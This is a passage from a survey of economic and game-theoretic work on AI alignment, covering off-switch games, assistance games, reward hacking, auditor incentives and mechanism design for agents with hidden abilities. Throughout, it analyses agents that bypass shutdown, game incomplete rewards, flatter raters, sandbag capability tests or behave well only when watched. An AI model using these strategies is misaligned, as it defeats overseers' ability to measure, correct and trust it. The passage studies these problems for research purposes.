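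The theorems about deference don't cover these cases because they assume the agent's beliefs follow correctly from an accurate prior and reward function. Carey noted that a wrong prior produces the same failures as the sign error. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the agent obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether its model predicts those orders. Carey replied that a system protected against only some kinds of error is still incorrigible when it has the others, and recommended relying on one small, verified shutdown module instead of the whole prior and reward function.

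The agent also needs an accurate model of how the principal makes choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines what happens to inferences about people's goals when that model is wrong. If the model assumes that people always choose optimally, any kind of error in the model can lead to wrong inferences. A common alternative, which the off-switch game uses to model mistakes, assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the better it is. An agent using this model can be wrong about how noisy people's choices are and still learn how they would rank different courses of action, but it can't safely be wrong about anything else.

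### When each player knows something the other doesn't

So far we have assumed that the principal knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an agent may avoid shutdown even when it shares the principal's payoffs, its beliefs are correct and she is perfectly rational.

In their main example, the principal wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

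| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code would be worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would be worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she responds the same way on each version, but the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking, although the agent bypasses her half the time.

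Garber and colleagues found that giving the principal more information can make the agent defer less. One might expect the reverse, because a player who knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, code of type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and code of type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the principal sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the agent always to ask, which yields 1 on average. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run type A without asking, which yields 4/3. Her extra information lets the pair avoid the −5 and run the code in every other case, but only if she can infer from the agent's question that the code is type B.

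In both examples the principal is better off, on average, when the agent sometimes acts without permission. Garber and colleagues proved that under optimal play extra information never lowers the expected payoff, regardless of how it affects deference. But a principal who discovers that her agent acted without permission can't tell from that alone whether it knew something useful or has gone wrong in the way Carey described.

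Communication solves the problem if the agent can tell the principal everything it has seen. In the file example, she would then run only compatible code, for an average payoff of 2, and the agent could always defer. But partial communication can make matters worse. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the agent one more message it can send makes it go from always deferring to almost never deferring.

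### Putting deference ahead of usefulness

One way to try to build an agent that reliably accepts shutdown is to make deference part of its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these goals, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

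In the off-switch example, waiting scores +1 on the first goal, deference, and acting at once scores −1, while the task payoff is between −10 and 10. Acting at once therefore loses 2 points on deference and gains at most 20 on the task. Leaving the three middle goals aside, the agent always waits if deference has more than ten times the weight of the task. It waits even if it is certain the action is good and the principal will decide by tossing a coin, although she would then be better off if it acted.

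The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or the principal's competence, and private information doesn't undermine it. A truthful agent that can describe its code could still achieve the payoff of 2 in the file example. But Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. To show that this agent does no harm on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches it off whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, and that shutdown is harmless.

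In practice, designers would have to train a system to recognise deference, truth and side effects, and it would do so imperfectly. Nayebi proved that in a single round the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned goals and in planning. A further theorem extends this to agents that act over many rounds and create copies of themselves, but only if each safety margin exceeds 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *M* is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task payoff. The smallest margin is less than the weight on the fourth goal, and *M* is more than four times that weight, so γ has to be below 1/9. Each round would then have to matter less than a ninth as much to the agent as the round before, which would exclude most agents that plan ahead.

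Nayebi also showed that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Several agents under one human

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents, each of which can choose between two actions or ask a human to choose. It defines a game as corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask. When the agents share the human's payoffs and neither's best move depends on what the other does, the results resemble those for a single agent, and both ask if they are uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough.

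The pattern changed when the agents thought their interests might conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues made them unsure whether they were playing a game in which each had one best move or a harmonic game, where the best move depends on the other player, as in rock-paper-scissors. With some beliefs about which game it was, an agent became less likely to ask the human as the human became more rational. A designer who gives a group of agents a more rational overseer could therefore end up with less oversight.

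In a second model, only one agent needs to be corrigible. It defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask for advice from a human who has seen the attacker's move. If the human is perfectly rational and on the defender's side, some uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the defender ask. If the human chooses at random, the defender is at best indifferent about asking. The model assumes the attacker doesn't know about the human's advice, but a real attacker might well discover it.

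### Can anyone solve these games?

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the blocks and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

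The researchers first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the blocks these assistants placed early in training were wrong, so they learned to do almost nothing. The best one built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. It built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 building actions, down from 200 when working alone.

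The assistant's usefulness to real people depended on that simulated human, as one would expect from the work on misspecified models. Simulated humans that played to maximise reward predicted real people's actions badly and built much too fast. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Human participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for an actual expert. With this assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone.

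The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The theory predicts this kind of behaviour from an agent that is uncertain about a shared goal. But the game has no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would accept shutdown.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language models in the same way. A simulated user would have a task in mind, the model would have to discover it through conversation, and a second model that knew the task would judge the result. Chatbots are commonly trained on human ratings, which gives them an incentive to make answers look good even when they aren't. A judge that knows the real task would weaken that incentive, though someone would still have to write down the tasks correctly.

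AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its strategies are close to the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward.

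Even this game has 10<sup>20</sup> joint strategies when the human has ten possible preferences and each player has ten actions. The researchers made the problem manageable by treating an assistant's strategy as a menu that pairs each human action with a response. The human picks the pair that best suits her current preference, so each added pair helps less as the menu grows. Efficient approximation methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

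The human's algorithm uses these methods to plan for both players and rarely changes its plan. The assistant's algorithm learns by trial and error how to respond to each human action, and adapts when the human's plan changes. Over time, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists believe that these two classes of computational problems are different.

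Learning can be slow. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting the guaranteed average shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a change of plan, the total grows no faster than √*T*, so 100 times as many rounds are enough.

The guarantee requires that the human's preferences don't depend on earlier rounds, and that the assistant has no private information, which excludes the situations Garber and colleagues studied. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas in the off-switch game it has to decide without having seen one. The human has to follow an algorithm too, but designers can program only the assistant.

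## What if the agent is rewarded for only part of what the principal wants?

In an assistance game, the agent receives the principal's own payoff. Most agents, human or artificial, are instead rewarded based on what somebody can measure, which leads to moral hazard. In the earlier example of a project that succeeds or fails, the principal lost 1 because she couldn't watch the agent, but a bonus for success still got the agent to work. Incentives can do more harm when the work has several aspects and she can measure only some of them.

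### Effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills that the tests measured. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality, or take poor care of the machines.

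In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent divides its attention among several tasks. The strain on the agent depends only on the total attention it gives, so giving more to one task makes it harder to give more to the others. The agent will do some work for a fixed wage, and it doesn't mind how that work is divided among the tasks.

Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into finishing on time, and the job is worthless. If the homeowner pays a fixed wage instead, the builder does a moderate amount of work and divides it between punctuality and care as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore contains no bonus. Earlier theories had struggled to explain why real contracts contain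 so few incentives.

The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. Restricting outside activities helps too, because it gives the agent fewer reasons to neglect the unmeasured work.

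The fixed wage succeeds only because the builder is already willing to work. If a reinforcement learner starts with no inclination to do its task, its designers have to reward something.

### Incomplete contracts and omitted goods

A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties probably don't intend the agreement to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but it states neither exception. People leave such gaps because they can't think of everything, because drafting and enforcement cost money, or because no court could verify the facts. They leave some gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

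Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found counterparts to most of these reasons in AI design. Designers overlook side effects, run out of time, or want something that no known method can teach. Human contracts work reasonably well because law and custom fill the gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI systems that could fill them in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the correct reward for every possible response to every prompt.

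In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how much harm can result when the reward leaves out part of what the principal wants. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for ad revenue and engagement quality.

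Suppose the quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below 0. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. But the system's reward is still growing, so it continues until the quantities are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles down, every omitted quantity ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase its reward. Their main theorem gives the condition under which any incomplete reward can lead to an arbitrarily large loss for the principal, provided the omitted quantities can fall far enough. For any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a bounded set, which means that gains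 in some quantities can't keep making up for ever greater losses in others. The condition fails if, for instance, each unit taken from an omitted good always yields one unit of a measured good that she values equally, because her total utility then need not fall.

The theorem concerns a reward that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the principal can gain if she regularly revises the reward based on the current state, or if the reward also discourages changes to things it doesn't otherwise cover. In the example, she could revise the reward when all four quantities reach 5.

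A fixed reward can be unsafe even if it includes everything people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people do, and finds that disastrous rewards can still exist. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate step towards its goal. If the agent has to go back and wait a long time after reaching the goal, a reward one twentieth as large as the goal's can be enough to keep it at the intermediate step forever.

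Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information a designer would have to provide to make a fixed reward for outcomes safe. Their lower bound is the number of safe outcomes the agent must know of before it is likely to find one it can bring about, multiplied by roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome. Suppose optimising an unrelated goal is worth about 0.01 to the designer, anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and a capable agent can bring about any given outcome in one environment out of a million. The bound is then 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the data used to train AI systems.

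Marklund and colleagues think the realistic figure is prohibitive, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But their theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Learning from examples depends on generalising more widely. Marklund and colleagues also proved that an agent with a very crude reward can do some good, as the recommendation system did at first, if something limits how hard it optimises.

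### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, as when OpenAI's boat-racing system drove in circles to collect points. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that some hacking is inevitable, although developers usually treat each case as a bug to fix. They derive this from five axioms: the quality of the agent's work has several dimensions; the evaluation covers only some of them; the agent responds to the evaluation; its resources are finite; and, when it has several tools, some pairs of tools interact in ways that create further dimensions of quality.

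In the model, the agent gives each measured dimension a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* when making choices, where *w* is the dimension's value to the principal, *r* is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. The agent gives an unmeasured dimension a weight of only (1 − λ)*w*.

Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between two equally valued qualities, only one of which is measured, and *w* and *r* both equal 1. The amount of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. When λ is 0.5, the measured quality has an effective weight of 1 and the other has 0.5. The agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.25, so it spends 0.8 on the measured quality and 0.2 on the other.

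| Share of motivation from the measure (λ) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort on the measured quality** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| **Effort on the unmeasured quality** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Value to the principal** | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.09 | 1 |

Wang and Huang proved that whenever λ is between 0 and 1 and the evaluation is incomplete, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and the principal gets less than she could. They acknowledge that this is essentially Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. Their new point is that designers can inspect an AI system's evaluator, which is often itself a neural network, calculate how much weight it gives each quality, and predict the direction of the hacking before release.

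Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index as its effective weight divided by its value to the principal. In the example with λ at 0.5, the index is 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the other. If human raters find it hard to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the index will be higher for pleasing users than for accuracy, and the model will flatter people.

The index is useful for ranking qualities, but Wang and Huang are wrong to state that an agent puts too little effort into any measured quality whose index is below 1, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If the evaluation weight in the example drops to 0.8, the measured quality's index is 0.9, but the agent still puts 76% of its effort into that quality when the ideal is 50%.

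Under their second theorem, an agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

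Wang and Huang's proof doesn't establish their conclusion that hacking must become ever more severe. Suppose there are 100 equally valued qualities and only one is measured, with λ still at 0.5. The principal gets 9.95 out of a possible 10, a loss of 0.5%, compared with 5% when one of two qualities was measured. Measuring one quality out of so many barely diverts the agent from its other motives. The proportional loss would keep growing only if the rewards for the few measured qualities kept growing too.

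The principal could also evaluate the whole job with a single overall score. In the example, an agent that maximises the sum of the two qualities divides its effort evenly. Wang and Huang object that the principal can use one number to steer the agent in only one direction, which leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled. One direction is enough if it is the right one, but it is hard to find a score that includes everything the principal values.

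The theorem depends most on the fixed gap, λ. If λ is 0, the agent divides its effort ideally no matter how little anyone measures. Wang and Huang say their result holds for every training method, but this assumes that no method can close the gap. They propose to estimate the gap by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which would be difficult if the agent hides what it can do. The qualities may also be related, so that work on a measured one improves the others. Wang and Huang accept that this would reduce the distortion, but not eliminate it unless the relation is perfect. They haven't yet tested their prediction that giving the same model more tools makes its unmeasured work worse.

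"Equilibrium" here means only that the agent responds optimally to a fixed evaluator. Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable agent would gain by making its work harder to evaluate, and that greater ability could therefore leave the principal worse off.

### Giving the evaluator a reason to check

In practice evaluators have incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the economics of crime, in which a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the penalty. In the paper's setup, one AI system, the solver, answers questions honestly or dishonestly, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check each answer.

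Suppose the solver gains 1 from a dishonest answer and loses 4 if the auditor catches it. The auditor gains 9 for catching a dishonest answer, but loses 1 for each check and another 1 if the checked answer was honest. No combination of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the solver is always honest, the auditor only loses by checking, so it stops. The solver then does better by cheating, which makes checking worthwhile. Once the auditor checks every answer, the solver goes back to being honest.

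There is an equilibrium in which the solver and auditor both choose at random. The auditor checks 25% of answers, so the solver's average loss from cheating equals its gain (0.25 × 4 = 1). The solver is honest 80% of the time, which makes the auditor indifferent about checking. Doubling the penalty for cheating halves the rate of checking to 12.5% but leaves honesty at 80%. To get more honesty, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch from 9 to 99 makes the solver honest 98% of the time. No reward for catches can raise honesty to 100%, because the auditor would then have nothing to catch.

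If the principal could commit the auditor to checking 26% of answers regardless of what it found, the solver's best response would always be honesty. But an auditor that learns from its own rewards would drift away from that rule, and training doesn't generally settle at the random equilibrium either. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller tries eight sets of rewards, sees how the solver and auditor behave after adapting to each, and increasingly picks the sets that have served the principal best.

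The experiment used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. The principal valued a correct program at 1, a wrong one that the auditor caught at 0.5, declining at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected wrong program at −1. Over training, the share of problems that received a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended at about 60% under each of two sets of fixed rewards, and at 62.2% when only the solver was trained.

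On 400 problems from another benchmark, the system trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward systems. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the untrained model by the principal's own values. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once. The fixed-reward systems stayed close to where they had started and did not swing between honesty and cheating, so the experiment supports changing the rewards but does not confirm the theory of why fixed rewards fail.

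### Choosing a reward that differs from the goal

The principal may do best by offering a reward that differs from her own values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward as a leader-follower game. The principal leads by picking a reward, and a language model follows by maximising that reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Developers use such a penalty to keep the model's text fluent, but it also preserves the original model's biases.

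In their example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. The model's new probabilities are proportional to the old ones multiplied by *e* to the power of each response's reward. If the leader uses the user's values as the rewards, the probability of the neutral response rises only to 23%, and the user gets an average value of 1.23. If the leader sets the rewards to 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

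Even larger rewards would push the model further but risk incoherent text and reward hacking, so the leader sets a maximum. Wang and colleagues proved that the best reward under this limit gives the maximum to responses the user values above some threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with, which is 1.69 in the example.

In experiments, a smoother version of this rule guided two models with 8 billion parameters. It produced the highest average reward in all four settings, though the gains were modest. In one setting it scored 3.40, compared with 3.26 for the standard method and 2.95 for the unguided model. GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those of three alternatives in 67% to 70% of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, two equally good methods that tied a third of the time would also score 67%. The theory assumes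 that the leader knows what the user values. It corrects for a biased model, but not for qualities missing from the leader's estimate of those values.

Designers can also give different rewards to copies of the same model, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom advised dividing tasks between jobs. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) studied a designer who can reward only broad features of the output and then combines what the copies produce. They proved that, to achieve something no single reward could, the combination must do at least one of three things: go beyond what any one copy can produce, bring together qualities that the copies had separately, or escape a constraint that limited each copy. They found examples of all three when GPT-5.4 and two other OpenAI models compiled lists of academic references.

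### Rewarding the agent for a joint payoff

*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a conversation with an AI assistant as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the user asks a vague question and the assistant answers it directly, each gets a payoff of 1. If the user gives details and the assistant adds a useful follow-up to its answer, each gets 3. The assistant can move the conversation towards the better outcome by asking for clarification, but doing so lowers its own immediate payoff.

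GTAlign trains a model to write out a payoff table before replying and to choose the action with the highest joint payoff, which is the square root of the product of the user's and the assistant's payoffs. Payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore score 0.3, while two payoffs of 0.5 score 0.5, even though both pairs average 0.5. Multiplying one side's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change which outcome ranks highest, though it can when payoffs are averaged. Adding a constant to one side's payoffs can still change the top outcome.

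The researchers chose both payoffs. Half of the user's payoff depends on the quality of the answer, and the other half rewards short answers and brief reasoning. The assistant's payoff is 40% for quality, 20% for brevity and 40% for setting out the game correctly. This last part is a training target, and there is no evidence that it matches any goal the model had before training.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the joint payoff gave the highest joint payoff on all four kinds of task. Users did not always benefit from the assistant's share in it. By the researchers' own measure, they did better on three of the four when training used the user's payoff alone:

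| User's payoff after training | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On the user's payoff alone** | 0.378 | 0.472 | 0.735 | 0.751 |
| **On the joint payoff** | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.622 |

Three people gave the GTAlign model's answers an average rating of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained to imitate good answers. They didn't rate the model trained on the user's payoff alone, so their ratings don't show whether including the assistant's payoff helped.

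Zhu and colleagues also showed that a company running the assistant can edit the payoff table while the model is writing its reply. When users pay by the word, for instance, adding a cost for length to their payoffs makes the model answer directly when it would otherwise have asked a question. They acknowledge that a company could use the same method to manipulate its users. The company would then be a second principal and, unlike the user, would have access to the agent's payoffs.

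## Can rules be designed for an agent whose goals and abilities are unknown?

To choose a good reward, a principal needs some idea of what the agent wants and can do. Developers of AI systems often know neither for certain, since both emerge from training. They can test a system, but if the results determine what they later let it do, the system may have a reason to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with such situations, studies what rules a designer should set when participants will use their private information to their own advantage.

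### Making honesty and obedience worthwhile

According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), mechanism design began in 1960 with Leonid Hurwicz, who defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule turns the messages into an outcome. An auction is a mechanism in this sense, and so is a safety test that determines whether a company releases an AI model.

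Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. All values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. If the seller claims $80 instead, only the $100 buyer will buy, but at $90, so the average rises to $45. The seller therefore has an incentive to lie, and so does the buyer.

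The mediator can remove the temptation to lie by changing the rules. When the values are $0 and $20, the price is now $20. When they are $80 and $100, it is $80. In both cases, the mediator cancels the sale one time in six. The $0 seller now averages $33.33 whether they lie or not. But one time in twelve, these rules prevent a trade that would have benefited both sides.

A designer could imagine endless other rules, including ones that expect people to lie and correct for it. The revelation principle shows that the designer only has to search among rules that make honesty and obedience worthwhile, because these can produce any outcome that other rules can produce in equilibrium. Suppose that under some set of rules, people lie and disobey in equilibrium. A mediator could instead ask them for the truth, work out which lies they would have told and what they would then have done, and recommend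 those actions. Nobody gains by deceiving this mediator, who is already carrying out each person's best strategy.

### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. An agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, and its information, including how much it will be able to learn about the situation. The principal first commits to the rules. The agent, which knows its type, then reports on it. The principal recommends a plan and attaches a reward to each action, with minus infinity for anything she forbids. The agent then learns more about the situation and acts. The rules have to deter lies, disobedience, and combinations of the two, such as feigning weakness in order to do something dangerous later.

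A report can be a test score, a request for permission, or the agent's record during a trial period, as well as a statement. An able agent can fail a hard test on purpose, but a weak one can't pass it by pretending, so only some lies are possible. Bergemann and colleagues proved that the revelation principle still holds with this restriction. It seems reasonable to assume that agents can't fake ability on most tests, though a model that had seen the answers in training could.

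There is evidence that models can hide ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told language models to aim for particular scores on a test of general knowledge. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform in this way. The experiment doesn't show that models would choose to underperform without being told to. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with publicly available weights and found none that reliably concealed misaligned goals without being set up to do so.

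Sandbagging could also develop in a model that doesn't understand its situation. If developers retrain or discard models whose misconduct they detect, the remaining models will tend to be those that misbehave only when nobody is looking. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this selection can have the same result as deliberate strategy.

### Capping what the agent may do

In their main example, the state is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the right action equals the state. Only the agent sees the state. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the action and the state. The agent wants the action to exceed the state by an amount *b*, its bias. If it is free to choose, it picks the state plus *b*, so with a bias of 0.25, her loss is always 0.25², or 0.0625.

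Suppose she sets a maximum of 0.75. The agent still overshoots by 0.25 when the state is below 0.5, and chooses 0.75 when it is higher. States between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so no other single action would serve her better there. Her expected loss falls to about 0.042. The best cap is generally 1 − *b*, as long as *b* is at most 0.5. (If she chose the action herself without knowing the state, she would pick 0.5 and lose about 0.083.)

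Now suppose half of all agents are weak and can't take actions above 0.9, while the rest are able and have no such limit. If the weak agents have a bias of 0.3 and the able ones 0.1, the best caps are 0.7 for the weak and 0.9 for the able. An able agent has no reason to feign weakness, since that would get it a tighter cap. A weak agent would like the looser cap but can't pass the test. The principal can therefore do as well as if she knew every agent's type.

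If the biases are reversed, she would like to give the weak agents a cap of 0.9 and the able ones 0.7. But then an able agent can deliberately fail the test to get 0.9. To prevent this, the cap must never fall as ability rises. The best she can do is give everyone the same cap, about 0.78, so the test doesn't help her.

| When abler agents are more biased | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|
| **She knows every agent's type** | 0.031 |
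| **One cap for everyone** | 0.033 |
| **Tighter cap for agents that test as able** | 0.036 |

Leading AI companies follow a policy similar to the one in the last row, requiring stricter safeguards for systems that show more dangerous capabilities. In this model, the policy backfires if more capable systems are less aligned and understand how their scores will affect them. Using a single cap loses little here, but it rules out treating a capable, well-aligned system better.

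Bergemann and colleagues also solved the case in which bias rises and then falls with ability. The principal then gives agents of middling ability the same cap and gives a looser one to agents that prove they are very able. All these results assume that the principal knows how bias varies with ability, and nobody knows this for real AI systems. If she wrongly believes that more able agents are less biased, and so gives the weak agents in the example a cap of 0.7 and the able ones a cap of 0.9, her average loss is 0.039, which is higher than with a single cap.

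### Average alignment and certainty about it

Developers may have to choose between a training method that produces a low bias on average and one whose results are more predictable. To compare them, Bergemann and colleagues assume that all agents are fully capable, and describe each method by the mean and variance of the biases it might produce. They call low variance "interpretability", although the word usually refers to understanding how a model works internally.

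If the agent is free to choose, the principal's expected loss is the squared mean plus the variance, so the two are interchangeable. They are also interchangeable in setting the best cap, which is 1 minus the square root of that same sum. As long as no possible bias exceeds this cap, offering agents a choice of permissions can't improve on it. But the two are not interchangeable in how much they are worth to her once she uses the best cap:

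| Average bias | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss if the bias is certain** | 0.0087 | 0.0417 | 0.0747 |
| **Loss if it is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or lower** | 0.0154 | 0.0441 | 0.0726 |

Certainty about the agent's alignment helps the principal most when the agent is well aligned on average, because she then gives it more freedom and has more to lose if it is less aligned than she expected. Similarly, better average alignment helps her more when she is more certain of it. But at an average bias of 0.4, uncertainty helps slightly, because the cap is already tight enough to limit the damage from an agent with a bias of 0.5, while an agent with a bias of 0.3 makes better use of the remaining freedom.

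She would still benefit from knowing a particular agent's bias. If she could find out whether it was 0.3 or 0.5, she would set the cap at 0.7 or 0.5 accordingly, and her average loss would fall from 0.0726 to 0.0687. The last column compares two training methods, one of which always produces the same bias. Research that reveals an existing system's bias is useful in every column.

### Rewards that depend on another agent

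With several agents, the principal can use what each agent knows about the others. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, the state is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, two agents each see a high signal. If it is bad, one sees a high signal and the other a low one. The principal wants both to act if the state is good and neither to act if it is bad, but the agents always want to act.

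An agent that sees a high signal gives a two-thirds chance that the other saw one too. An agent that sees a low signal knows that the other saw a high one. The principal scores each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report:

| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Report high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Report low** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a high signal expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying. With a low signal, it expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. The principal also subtracts whatever the agent gains from acting and forbids every action except the one she wants. Both agents then report honestly and do what she wants. Bergemann and colleagues proved that such a scheme can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others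 and the rewards are large enough.

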